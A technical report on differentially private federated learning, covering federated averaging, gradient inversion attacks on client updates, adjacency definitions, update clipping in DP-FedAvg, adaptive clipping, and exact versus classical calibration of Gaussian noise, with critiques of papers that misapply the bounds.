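# Differentially private federated learning with Gaussian noise: calibration, amplification by sampling, and the settings the bounds do not cover

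## Federated training and the differential privacy guarantee

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the change in the model to a central server, which combines the changes. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's or organisation's data, and engineers usually achieve it by adding random noise. The two techniques are used together because federated learning restricts where the raw data travels, while differential privacy restricts what the trained model can reveal about it. Noise makes the model less accurate, so much of the research has focused on how little noise is enough and what must be true of a training run for that amount to suffice.

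### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard algorithm come from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind, and called each participant a client. The same scheme works when the clients are a handful of organisations with large databases. Training runs in rounds, and a round of their algorithm, federated averaging, goes like this:

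1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters, w).
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; batch), where ℓ is the error and η the step size. It may go through its data once or several times.
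3. The client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with, and sends the difference to the server. This difference is the client update. (In the original pseudo-code the client returns the whole new model, which comes to the same thing.)
4. The server averages the updates, with more weight for clients that hold more data, and adds the average to the model.

The clients take many steps between messages because communication is the bottleneck. A phone typically takes part only while it is charging and on free wi-fi, and its upload link is slow, whereas computing on a small local dataset takes very little time. Letting clients do more work per round reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with federated SGD, in which each client computes and sends a single gradient per round.

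McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts from 763,430 users with 1,600 tokens (roughly, words) each. In a round, a user's client took 20 steps of 80 tokens each and returned one vector of 1.35 million numbers.

### What an update gives away

The numbers a client sends are computed from its data, and sometimes the data is easy to recover from them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues noted this in a footnote to the original federated learning paper. If a model represents text only by which words occur in it, the gradient is non-zero only at the words the user typed, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell which words those were.

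The gradients of a neural network can reveal training data just as directly. Suppose the first layer connects every value of an input x to every neuron, and neuron j computes w_j·x + b_j and passes the result on if it is positive. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights w_j is c_j·x and the gradient for the constant b_j is c_j, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. Training on a batch of several examples gives some protection, because each neuron's gradient then mixes the examples that activated it.

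That protection is weaker than people thought. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) finds neurons that only one example activated, recovers that example by division, and subtracts its contribution from the other neurons. This leaves more neurons with a single example, and the process repeats. A server that only observed an honest training round recovered 94 to 100% of the images, with their labels, in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack needs a single gradient per client, as in federated SGD, and a network whose first layer has the fully connected form above. Most modern image models start with a different kind of layer.

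Other attackers start from a guessed input, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists large batches, leakage over several rounds and the gradients of language models among the targets that attackers have since reached. But in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on modern image classifiers and object detectors and found reconstruction improbable in realistic configurations, even when the client trains on one image at a time. They assumed a server that follows the protocol, excluded attacks that use a generative model of the data, and left open whether the result holds for data other than images.

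These findings are compatible because how much an update reveals depends on the architecture, the number of local steps and the attacker's prior knowledge. A patient or phone owner can check none of these. The European Union (2025), in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, advises against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, though it accepts that reconstruction may not be possible in most cases. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose sensitive information, and the providers did not extend the project. The pilot used tabular data, for which a fully connected first layer is common, and the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 rows from data of this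 kind.

Hiding the individual updates does not stop the finished model from leaking training data. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites a large body of work in which attackers extracted exact copies of training text from production language models just by querying them.

### The definition, in symbols and in words

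A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better one may follow. Differential privacy instead bounds what any attacker can learn, whatever the method and whatever the attacker already knows. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data; such datasets are adjacent. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

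Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here M is the entire training run, and its output is the final model, or the series of models if an observer sees every round. Either dataset can be D, so the bound holds in both directions.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ is negligible. If 1% of training runs without Ana's phone produce a keyboard model that suggests her street address, then with her phone that chance must be between about 0.37% (1%/e) and 2.7% (e × 1%). If an attacker initially thinks it equally likely that Ana did or did not take part, then after studying the model they can be at most 73% sure that she did, because e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

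The factor grows quickly with ε. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but commonly accept values up to 10 in deep learning. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the bound at ε = 10 would let Ana's 1% become a certainty, so it rules out little in the worst case, even if no known attack comes close to it.

The δ is an allowance for failure. In the worst case, a procedure could meet the definition and still expose each record with probability δ, so the guide recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of records. Gaussian noise does not fail this abruptly, because its guarantee still holds for any smaller positive δ at a larger ε.

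Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences about a person that need no data from them. The US standards agency, NIST (2023), illustrates this with two imagined worlds in its draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed. In one world, a person lives an ordinary life with a phone and a bank card. In the other, the same person lives in a remote cabin and nobody knows they exist. Differential privacy makes any outcome about equally likely in both worlds. But if a hospital model reveals that a drug rarely works in people over eighty, an insurer can apply this to an eighty-five-year-old who never took part.

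### Which datasets count as adjacent

The definition depends on what "differ in one unit of data" means, which requires choosing what the unit is and how it may differ. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) treats these two choices separately.

The guarantee can protect a single record, such as one sentence or one X-ray, or everything that a client holds. Record-level privacy is the weaker guarantee when a client holds many related records. For example, a keyboard user may type the same secret phrase dozens of times, and hiding one occurrence does not hide the others. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues therefore called two datasets adjacent if one can be formed from the other by adding or removing all of one user's examples.

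A record-level guarantee can be converted into a user-level one, but the result is too weak to be useful when users have many records. A record-level (ε, δ) guarantee implies a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for a user with k records. *How to DP-fy ML* gives an example with ε = 2, δ = 10⁻²⁴ and 20 records per user, where the user-level guarantee has ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. This allows one user's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of e^40, which is no meaningful protection. Designers who want client-level privacy therefore have to clip each client's whole update and add enough noise to mask it.

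When the clients are hospitals, the unit of privacy is often a patient's records rather than the whole client, because the patients are the people who need protection. Client-level privacy would hide whether a given hospital took part, which may be public knowledge. With only a few hospitals, the noise needed to hide one of them would also overwhelm the contributions of the others.

Depending on the definition, two datasets are adjacent if one can be obtained from the other by adding or removing a unit, replacing a unit with any other, or replacing a unit with a blank that contributes zero. The Gaussian mechanism computes the exact answer, here the sum of the client updates, and adds independent normally distributed noise to every coordinate. The standard deviation of the noise is the noise multiplier z times the sensitivity, which is the most the answer can change between adjacent datasets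 and so can depend on the definition of adjacency. For a single release, z alone determines the guarantee, regardless of the number of model parameters.

Suppose the clients clip each update, scaling it down if necessary so that its length is at most S, and the noise has standard deviation S.

| Relation | Largest change in the sum | Noise multiplier z |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a client | S | 1 |
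| Replace a client's data with a blank | S | 1 |
| Replace a client's data with any other data | 2S | 0.5 |

Replacing an update can change the sum by twice as much as adding or removing one, because the old and new updates can point in opposite directions, just as swapping a −1 for a +1 changes a total by 2. The training run is the same in all three rows, but in the last row the stated noise multiplier is half as large and the stated ε is higher.

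The same ε can give different amounts of protection depending on the relation used. Replacing a client means removing one and adding another, so the inequality applies twice, and a guarantee of ε = 1 under adding or removing becomes ε = 2 under replacement. The permitted factor rises from 2.7 to 7.4. An ε of 1 under replacement is therefore roughly twice as strong as an ε of 1 under either of the other relations. Comparing two published values requires knowing the privacy unit and the relation behind each.

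Pillutla and colleagues explain why the weaker relations are still popular. Adding or removing a client matches what a person wants to know when deciding whether to opt out, but it makes the two datasets different sizes, so the analysis has to keep the size secret. Replacing a client with a blank avoids this because both datasets keep the same number of entries, and one client sends zeros.

### The running example

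Two properties extend the guarantee from one noisy sum to a whole training run. Post-processing means that further computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. Composition means that several private releases from the same data are still jointly private, and in the simplest bound their ε's and δ's each add up.

The rest of this report uses one set of numbers, from a table in the 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues, to show how useful the different results are.

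| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clients | 1,000,000 |
| Sampling rate q (chance that a given client joins a given round) | 0.001 |
| Rounds | 10,000 |
| Noise multiplier z | 1 |
| δ | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Protected unit and relation | one client, added or removed |

In each round, the server decides independently whether to include each client, so the number of participants varies, with a mean of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 30. Each client joins an average of 10 of the 10,000 rounds, and about 45 of the million clients never join. The noise on the sum of updates has standard deviation S in every coordinate. The server divides the sum by the expected 1,000 participants, so the noise on the average update has standard deviation S/1,000.

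The δ of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ is the number of clients (one million) raised to the power −1.1, a common rule of thumb. This is less cautious than it looks, because a mechanism that exposed each client with probability δ would expose 0.25 clients in expectation. The Gaussian mechanism does not fail abruptly like this, which makes the value easier to defend.

For these settings, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues reported a total of ε = 1.39 after 10,000 rounds. Adding up the per-round values of ε would give 100 even if each were only 0.01. The reported total is much lower because the rounds are combined with a tighter method, and because an observer does not know which clients took part in which round.

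## Clipping: limiting what one client can change

The Gaussian mechanism works only if the sensitivity is finite. For a computation f and adjacent datasets D and D′,

sensitivity of f = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and the maximum runs over every adjacent pair, however unlikely. Counting clients has sensitivity 1, because adding a client changes the count by 1. Summing client updates has no finite sensitivity. An update is the total of a client's local steps, each step is a multiple of a gradient, and nothing limits the gradient of a neural network. A client with corrupt or very unusual data can return an update a thousand times longer than anyone else's. However much noise the server adds, some possible client would still stand out above it.

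Clipping every update Δ to a maximum length S, the clipping norm, makes the sensitivity finite:

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖).

With S = 15, clipping shortens an update of length 30 to 15 without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 10 unchanged.

### DP-FedAvg, line by line

McMahan and colleagues built clipping and noise into federated averaging for their next-word predictor and called the result DP-FedAvg. It works as follows:

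1. Before training, each client k gets a weight w_k = min(n_k/ŵ, 1), where n_k is the number of examples it holds and ŵ is a cap. Clients with more than ŵ examples count no more than a client with exactly ŵ. W is the sum of all the weights.
2. In each round, the server includes each client independently with probability q. (Ordinary federated averaging picks a fixed number of clients.)
3. Each selected client trains on its own data, starting from the model it received. After every local step it checks how far the model has moved and, if the distance exceeds S, pulls the model back to distance S. The update it returns therefore has length at most S.
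4. The server adds up the weighted updates w_kΔ_k and divides by a total weight, for which there are two options (below).
5. The server adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of this average, with standard deviation z times the sensitivity of the average, and adds the result to the model.

The engineers fix the noise multiplier z in advance, from the ε they want and the number of rounds they plan.

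Step 3 can clip the update as one long vector (flat clipping) or clip each layer separately (per-layer clipping). With per-layer clipping, layer j has its own limit S_j, and the whole update has length at most S = √(S₁² + … + S_m²). The simplest choice is S_j = S/√m. The Reddit model had 11 parameter vectors, so S = 15 gives each a limit of about 4.5. Under flat clipping, a very large update in one layer causes all the others to be scaled down too. Per-layer clipping avoids this but can change the direction of the whole update. The privacy guarantee depends only on S, so it is the same for both.

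### The sensitivity of the two averages

The first option in step 4 is to divide by qW, the expected total weight in a round. Adding client k to the sample changes the sum by w_kΔ_k, which has length at most S because w_k ≤ 1. The denominator does not change, so the sensitivity is S/(qW). With equal weights, this is the S/1,000 in the running example.

This argument treats W as a constant, but W is a sum over all clients, so it changes when a client joins the dataset. The server should therefore fix W in advance, for instance from a public estimate, and not recompute it from the clients.

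The second option is to divide by the actual total weight of the clients who took part. To keep a nearly empty round from producing a tiny denominator, the server uses max(qW_min, Σw_k), with W_min chosen in advance. Write N for the sum, M for the denominator and A = N/M for the average, with primes for the values after one more client joins. Then

A′ − A = (N′ − N)/M′ + A · (M − M′)/M′.

The first term has length at most S/(qW_min), as before. In the second term, A is an average of vectors of length at most S, so its length is also at most S. The denominator grows by at most 1, and M′ is at least qW_min, so the second term also has length at most S/(qW_min). The sensitivity is therefore at most 2S/(qW_min).

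The factor of two arises because a new client both adds its own vector to a true average and reduces every other client's share. Suppose 999 clients each send +S and a thousandth sends −S. The true average falls from S to 0.998S, a change of 2S/1,000. With a fixed denominator of 1,000, the result goes from 0.999S to 0.998S, a change of S/1,000.

Using the actual weight therefore requires at least twice as much noise for the same z. With the fixed denominator, when the number of participants varies by about 3%, as in the running example, the model's step is a few percent too long or too short, but its direction is unaffected. McMahan and colleagues compared the two without noise, at about 100 users per round, found no significant difference in convergence, and used the fixed denominator from then on.

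### The Reddit experiment

The sensitivity of the average is S divided by the expected number of users per round. With S = 20 and 100 expected users, it is 0.2, so z = 1 requires noise with standard deviation 0.2 in every coordinate. That much noise destroyed the model's accuracy, which began to suffer late in training once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.012. The remedy was to include more users in each round. With S = 15 and 5,000 expected users, z = 1 requires a standard deviation of only 0.003.

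The non-private model predicted 17.5% of next words correctly after 4,120 rounds with 100 users each. The private model matched this accuracy after 4,980 rounds with about 5,000 users each, drawn from 763,430, with a guarantee of (ε, δ) = (4.6, 10⁻⁹). This took about 60 times as much computation. Stronger guarantees lowered accuracy to 17.0% at ε = 2.3 and 16.3% at ε = 2.0. For comparison, the researchers had seen accuracy fall by 2.5 points from training on a different body of text.

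The accuracy figures for the private models are estimates. Full-size runs took a lot of computation, so the researchers trained with about 100 users per round, added the noise that a full-size run would have needed, and computed ε as if they had done the full-size run. To check this method, they trained two models with S = 15 and noise of 0.012, one with 100 users per round and one with 1,250, and the accuracy curves were almost identical. They did not make this comparison at 5,000 users, although a larger sample should, if anything, give a steadier average.

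As far as its authors knew, this was the first model trained with user-level privacy. It showed that a service with enough users can achieve privacy by using more computation instead of losing accuracy. A hospital network cannot do this because it has no more hospitals to sample.

### Protecting one record when the client takes many steps

The number of local steps does not matter for client-level privacy, because clipping limits the final update to length at most S, however the client computed it. Hospitals usually want to protect single patients, though, which requires a different argument.

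Replacing one of a client's n records can change its clipped update by almost 2S, even if the client takes only one local step. The change is not limited to 2S/n, which would allow n times less noise, even though the client computes something like an average over its records. Suppose a client has 1,000 records, a step size of 1 and S = 1. If 999 of the records have gradients of length about 1 and the last has a gradient of length one million, the average gradient has length about 1,000 and points in almost the same direction as the outlier's. Clipping shortens it to 1. Replacing the outlier with a record whose gradient is equally long but points the opposite way reverses the clipped update almost exactly, so the two updates are almost 2S apart.

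Clipping a client's whole update to norm S limits the combined effect of its records but not any one record's share. Adding or removing one record can change the clipped update by as much as 2S, since the client sends an update in both cases. Replacing the client's entire dataset could not change it by more. If this clipping is the only limit on a record's effect, noise that hides one record has to be large enough to hide the whole client.

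To get the factor of 1/n, the client must clip each record's gradient separately to a length of at most c. At the first step, both runs use the model the server sent out, so 999 of the 1,000 clipped gradients are the same for both datasets and the average changes by at most 2c/n. After that step, the two runs have different models. At the second step, every record's gradient may differ, including those of the 999 records that the datasets share, so the worst-case bound on the change becomes 2c per step. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) likewise gives a bound on the sum of clipped gradients that increases in proportion to the number of local steps.

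A client can keep the factor of 1/n in two sound ways. It can add noise at every local step, so that the analysis can treat each intermediate model as released and combine the privacy losses of the steps, or it can compute only one gradient per round, at the model the server sent. *DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Each client clips every record's gradient, sums the clipped gradients, adds noise and only then divides by n. Two adjacent datasets differ by a replaced record, so n is the same for both and dividing by it reveals nothing. This requires giving up the extra local steps that let federated averaging use less communication. Nair and colleagues try to recover the lost speed by having the server rescale the noisy average using past rounds, which needs no further access to the data.

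Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, make the mistake described above. Their clients clip the trained parameters, not the update, to a length S, and the paper gives the sensitivity to one record as 2S/n. The derivation equates the parameters that minimise the average loss with the average of the parameters that minimise each record's loss, which is false in general. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y as w·x. Ninety-nine records have x = 0, so their losses do not depend on w, and the hundredth has x = 1 and a very large y. Training fits w to the hundredth record, and clipping reduces it to S. If that record's y changes sign, the clipped weight becomes −S. The weight changes by 2S, but the formula gives 2S/100, so the noise is a hundred times too small in this case. The gap widens as clients hold more data, because Wei and colleagues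 calibrate the noise to the size of the smallest local dataset. Talaei (2024), in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"*, corrected the paper's convergence bound but kept its sensitivity.

Recent work is still unclear on this point. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to forecast passenger numbers for Chinese high-speed rail. Each client takes five local steps, clips the whole update to S and adds noise with a standard deviation of 8S. The paper claims privacy for one record but does not state the sensitivity. It avoids the large error because it does not divide by the number of records. However, the sensitivity is 2S, so the true noise multiplier is 4, and an accountant that used 8 would report an ε that is too low.

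Differential privacy concerns the worst-case change in an update, which a bound on the expected change does not limit. *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (2023) nevertheless concludes that its training method is more private than DP-FedAvg because it finds a smaller bound on the expected squared change in an update when one record changes. That bound also applies to the update before clipping. For a given S and z, both methods have the same guarantee, although updates that vary less may lose less to clipping, which would help accuracy.

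### Setting the clipping norm during training

If S is too small, clipping discards much of what clients learned. If it is too large, the noise, which is proportional to S, overwhelms their updates. On Reddit data, values between 10 and 20 worked about equally well, and lowering S to 7.9 after 4,885 rounds, with proportionally less noise, worked better than leaving it unchanged. These values do not carry over to other tasks. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) tested fixed norms from 0.28 to 0.85 on a handwriting task and from 16 to 135 on a task using Stack Overflow posts. Trying many values takes a lot of computation, and every trial run on private data adds to the privacy loss.

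Their alternative is to clip at a quantile of the update lengths, such as the median, and to estimate that quantile privately as training goes on. Along with its update, each client sends one bit: 1 if the update was within the current S, and 0 if it needed clipping. The server sums the bits, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b, and divides by the expected number of participants to get a noisy fraction b̃. It then adjusts the norm by

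S ← S · exp(−0.2 · (b̃ − γ)),

where γ is the target quantile, 0.5 for the median. If 80% of updates are within S, the server lowers S by about 6%. If every update exceeds S, it raises S by about 10%, which amounts to a tenfold increase in about 23 rounds. Andrew and colleagues start with a low S, because starting too high would add a great deal of noise in the first rounds.

The bits reveal something about the clients, so they use up part of the privacy budget. Let z_Δ be the noise multiplier for the updates. Dividing each released quantity by the standard deviation of its own noise gives unit noise everywhere. One client can then change the update part by at most 1/z_Δ and the bit part by at most 1/σ_b. These are perpendicular components of one longer vector, so the total change is at most √(z_Δ⁻² + σ_b⁻²). A single Gaussian release with noise multiplier z has a change of 1/z on this scale,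 and therefore

z = (z_Δ⁻² + σ_b⁻²)^(−1/2).

Using −½ and +½ as the bit's values instead of 0 and 1 reduces the extra noise the updates need, because one client can then change the sum by only ½. In the formula, 2σ_b replaces σ_b. The recommended σ_b is one twentieth of the expected number of participants. With 100 participants and a target of z = 1, the updates need z_Δ ≈ 1.005, which is 0.5% more noise than with a fixed S. With the 1,000 participants of the running example, the extra noise is about 0.005%.

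Clipping to the median update norm did as well as the best fixed norm chosen in hindsight on five of six benchmark tasks. Google's keyboard team later had trouble with adaptive clipping in deployment, however. The benchmark runs used 100 clients per round and only as much noise as the models could tolerate. Andrew and colleagues estimated that (5, 10⁻⁹)-differential privacy with less than a 5% loss in performance would require between 570 and 8,550 clients per round, depending on the task, from a population of one million.

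### Schemes that use update lengths without adding noise

In the method of Andrew and colleagues, S in each round depends only on noisy results that the server has already released, so the noise level reveals nothing new. Some other adaptive schemes lack this property. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) sets the noise in proportion to the longest gradient that remains after clipping, which adds less noise when gradients are short. But the sensitivity is a maximum over all possible data, and the longest gradient in the actual data can be smaller. Suppose S = 1 and every gradient has length 0.1. Adding one record with a gradient of length 1 makes the noise ten times larger. In a model with a million parameters, an observer can easily estimate the noise level from a single release and so tell whether the record was there.

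In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the server use the median length of the uploaded updates as the next clipping norm, without adding noise to it. This can be legitimate, because clients add noise to their gradients during local training, before uploading, and computing the length of an already private update is post-processing. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on the local noise, and the sensitivity used to calibrate that noise is again in doubt. As they describe it, a client clips its combined gradient rather than each record's gradient, so one record can change the result by 2S, while the noise is proportional to S.

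In Wang and colleagues' method, clients also send a validation score (the F1 score, a measure of accuracy), which the server uses to weight each update. The clients compute this score on their own data, and Wang and colleagues do not describe adding noise to it. The post-processing guarantee does not cover the score, because computing it uses the raw data again.

### The bias that clipping introduces

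Clipping also affects where training ends up. It shortens long updates and leaves short ones alone, so the average of the clipped updates can point in a different direction from the true average. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) shows with a simple example that choosing S by quantile does not remove this bias. Adapted to clients, the example has a model with one parameter x. Half the clients have the loss ½(x + 2)², which is lowest at x = −2, and half have ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. The average loss is lowest at x = −1. Suppose clients send their gradients and training starts at x = 4. The gradients are 6 and 4, and the median rule sets S = 4, since half of the gradients are no longer than that. After clipping, all clients send 4, so the model moves toward 0. At x = 1 the gradients are 3 and 1, and all clients send 1. As x approaches 0, S also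 shrinks to 0, and training stops there, although the true average gradient is 1.

The example assumes an exact median, no privacy noise and a starting point on one particular side. It proves that the bias can occur, but the results on the six benchmark tasks suggest that it is often harmless. The effect of the bias depends on how much the clients' data differ.

Shulgin also bounds the error when the server clips at a fixed quantile p. If the gradients have variance σ², an error proportional to σ²(1 − p) may remain no matter how small the steps are. The server can remove this error by raising p toward 1 during training while shrinking the step size, and Shulgin proves that this restores the usual rate of convergence. With privacy noise, the bound has another term, proportional to 1/(1 − p), because a higher quantile means a larger S and so more noise. Moving from the median to the 95th percentile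 cuts the first term to a tenth and makes the second ten times larger. The second term also falls with the square of the number of participants, so a phone service with thousands of clients per round can use a much higher quantile than ten hospitals can.

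## How much Gaussian noise is needed, for one round and for many

Clipping gives the sum of client updates a finite sensitivity, written Δ. The server still has to choose the standard deviation σ of the noise so that the release meets a chosen ε and δ. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the best-known rule:

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

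With Δ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε at the upper limit of its permitted range, the rule gives σ = 4.84, so the noise's standard deviation is almost five times the largest change one client can make. The rule adds more noise than necessary when ε is small and too little when ε is large.

### The privacy loss

The exact sums with and without one client, Ana's phone, differ by a vector of length at most Δ. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the component of the noisy sum along that vector helps an observer tell whether the phone took part. The problem therefore reduces to that component, a single number y, regardless of how many parameters the model has. In the worst case, y comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whose mean is 0 if Ana's phone stayed out and Δ if it took part.

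The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more likely that output is with Ana's phone than without it:

L(y) = ln(p_with(y) / p_without(y)) = (Δy − Δ²/2)/σ².

A loss of 1 means that the observed output was e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the phone took part. When it did take part, y = Δ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Substituting this gives

L = η + √(2η) · Z, with η = Δ²/(2σ²) = 1/(2z²).

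The privacy loss is therefore normally distributed, with mean η and variance 2η. At a noise multiplier of z = 1, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. Very large losses are rare but possible, so Gaussian noise can never satisfy the definition with δ = 0.

### The classical proof

If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. This is because, in any set of outputs, those with a loss of at most ε are at most e^ε times as likely with Ana's phone as without it, and the rest have a total probability of at most δ.

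It remains to bound the probability of a large loss. Write c = εσ/Δ, so that σ = cΔ/ε. The loss exceeds ε when Z exceeds t = c − ε/(2c). A standard bound on the normal distribution is

Pr[Z > t] ≤ e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)).

Once t is at least 1, the t in the denominator only helps, so it is enough that t² ≥ 2 ln(0.4/δ), where 0.4 is 1/√(2π) rounded. Expanding the square gives t² = c² − ε + ε²/(4c²), which is more than c² − ε. A sufficient condition is therefore

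c² ≥ 2 ln(0.4/δ) + ε.

This step uses the condition that ε is below 1, which keeps the last term below 1. Moving that bound into the logarithm gives c² = 2 ln(0.66/δ). The textbook proof allows only δ/2 for this tail and ends with 1.25 instead of 0.66. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) reproduces that proof's inequalities.

For large ε, the last term cannot be absorbed into a constant. Instead, c has to grow roughly like √ε, so σ = cΔ/ε shrinks only like 1/√ε, whereas the classical rule shrinks it like 1/ε. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) proves that, for every δ of practical interest, Gaussian noise needs σ ≥ Δ/√(2ε) once ε is large, so no better analysis can make the classical rule valid for large ε.

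### The exact condition

Balle and Wang also found the smallest σ that gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The classical proof overestimates the noise needed because it bounds the tail of the normal distribution instead of computing it, and because it counts the whole probability of every output with a loss above ε towards δ. The definition counts only the part of that probability above e^ε times the probability without Ana's phone.

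To find the exact condition, look for the set of outputs O that comes closest to breaking the definition, meaning the set with the largest value of

Pr[O with the phone] − e^ε · Pr[O without it].

An output increases this difference if its loss is above ε and reduces it otherwise. The worst set therefore contains every output with a loss of at least ε. From the formula for L(y), these are all the values y ≥ Δ/2 + εσ²/Δ. With the phone, y has mean Δ and falls in this range with probability Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Without it, the mean is 0 and the probability is Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ). The mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

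Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

Balle and Wang call the mechanism calibrated this way the analytic Gaussian mechanism. Their proof also covers clients whose updates are shorter than Δ, because the left side of the inequality gets smaller as the distance between the two sums shrinks.

No formula gives σ directly, but the left side falls as σ rises, so a computer can find σ by binary search. Take Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At σ = 3.5 the left side is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high, and at σ = 4 it is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower than necessary. The midpoint, 3.75, gives 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ and becomes the new upper end. Each further step halves the interval, and the search converges to about 3.73. It takes about forty steps to reach the precision of 10⁻¹² that Balle and Wang used in their experiments. Their program rewrites the expression slightly, because a direct calculation loses accuracy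 near the point where the first argument changes sign.

This table compares the two calibrations for Δ = 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | Actual δ with the classical σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 484 | 244 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

At ε = 1, the classical rule adds 30% more noise than necessary, and the resulting δ is about 240 times smaller than the target. At ε = 10, which is outside the formula's valid range, the actual δ is more than twice the target. With σ = 0.484, the guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ is ε ≈ 10.4 instead of 10. This error is small, but it grows quickly with ε.

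### Papers that use the formula outside its range

*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calculates the largest ε at which the classical rule holds. The limit is 7.47 for δ = 10⁻³, 8.43 for δ = 10⁻⁵ and 8.79 for δ = 10⁻⁶, all higher than the textbook proof covers. The paper also proves that any rule that sets the noise to a function of δ times Δ/ε fails once ε is large enough.

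They then listed twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that had used the classical rule, or an older version with 2 in place of 1.25, at values where it gives too little noise. Most of the papers used ε = 10, and their noise was between 3% and 20% too small. The worst case, with ε = 31.62 and δ = 10⁻⁴, needed σ = 0.198, but the formula gave 0.137. Under the exact condition, that σ gives an actual δ of about 0.2, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

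The mistake also appears in the federated learning literature. In *Communication and Energy Efficient Wireless Federated Learning with Intrinsic Privacy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) study phones that transmit their updates simultaneously, so that noise in the radio channel protects them. They state the classical rule as a theorem that holds for any ε above 0, but at δ = 10⁻⁵ the theorem is false for every ε above 8.43. A bachelor's thesis by Varsani (2025), *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning*, also gives the rule without a condition on ε. The error is harmless at ε = 0.5, but ε = 10 is a common choice in deep learning.

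Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, use the exact condition instead. Their clients are vehicles that jointly learn to choose routes through traffic. For the Gaussian baseline, each vehicle clips every model parameter to an interval of radius r and adds noise. One parameter can change by at most 2r, so they set Δ = 2r and take the smallest σ that satisfies Balle and Wang's inequality. The calibration is correct for any ε, but the guarantee applies to each parameter separately and is much weaker for the whole upload.

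An engineer who prefers a formula to a search can still have one that holds for all ε. Zhao and colleagues derived this one, for δ below 0.5:

σ = Δ · (c + √(c² + ε)) / (ε√2), with c² = ln(2/(√(16δ + 1) − 1)).

For δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives σ = 4.61 at ε = 1 and 0.542 at ε = 10, which is 24% and 8% more than the exact values. *A closed form scale bound for the (ε, δ)-differentially private Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) gives another formula. The search for the exact σ takes negligible computing time, so a server has little reason to accept the extra noise. The formulas are more useful as starting points for the search, or on very small devices.

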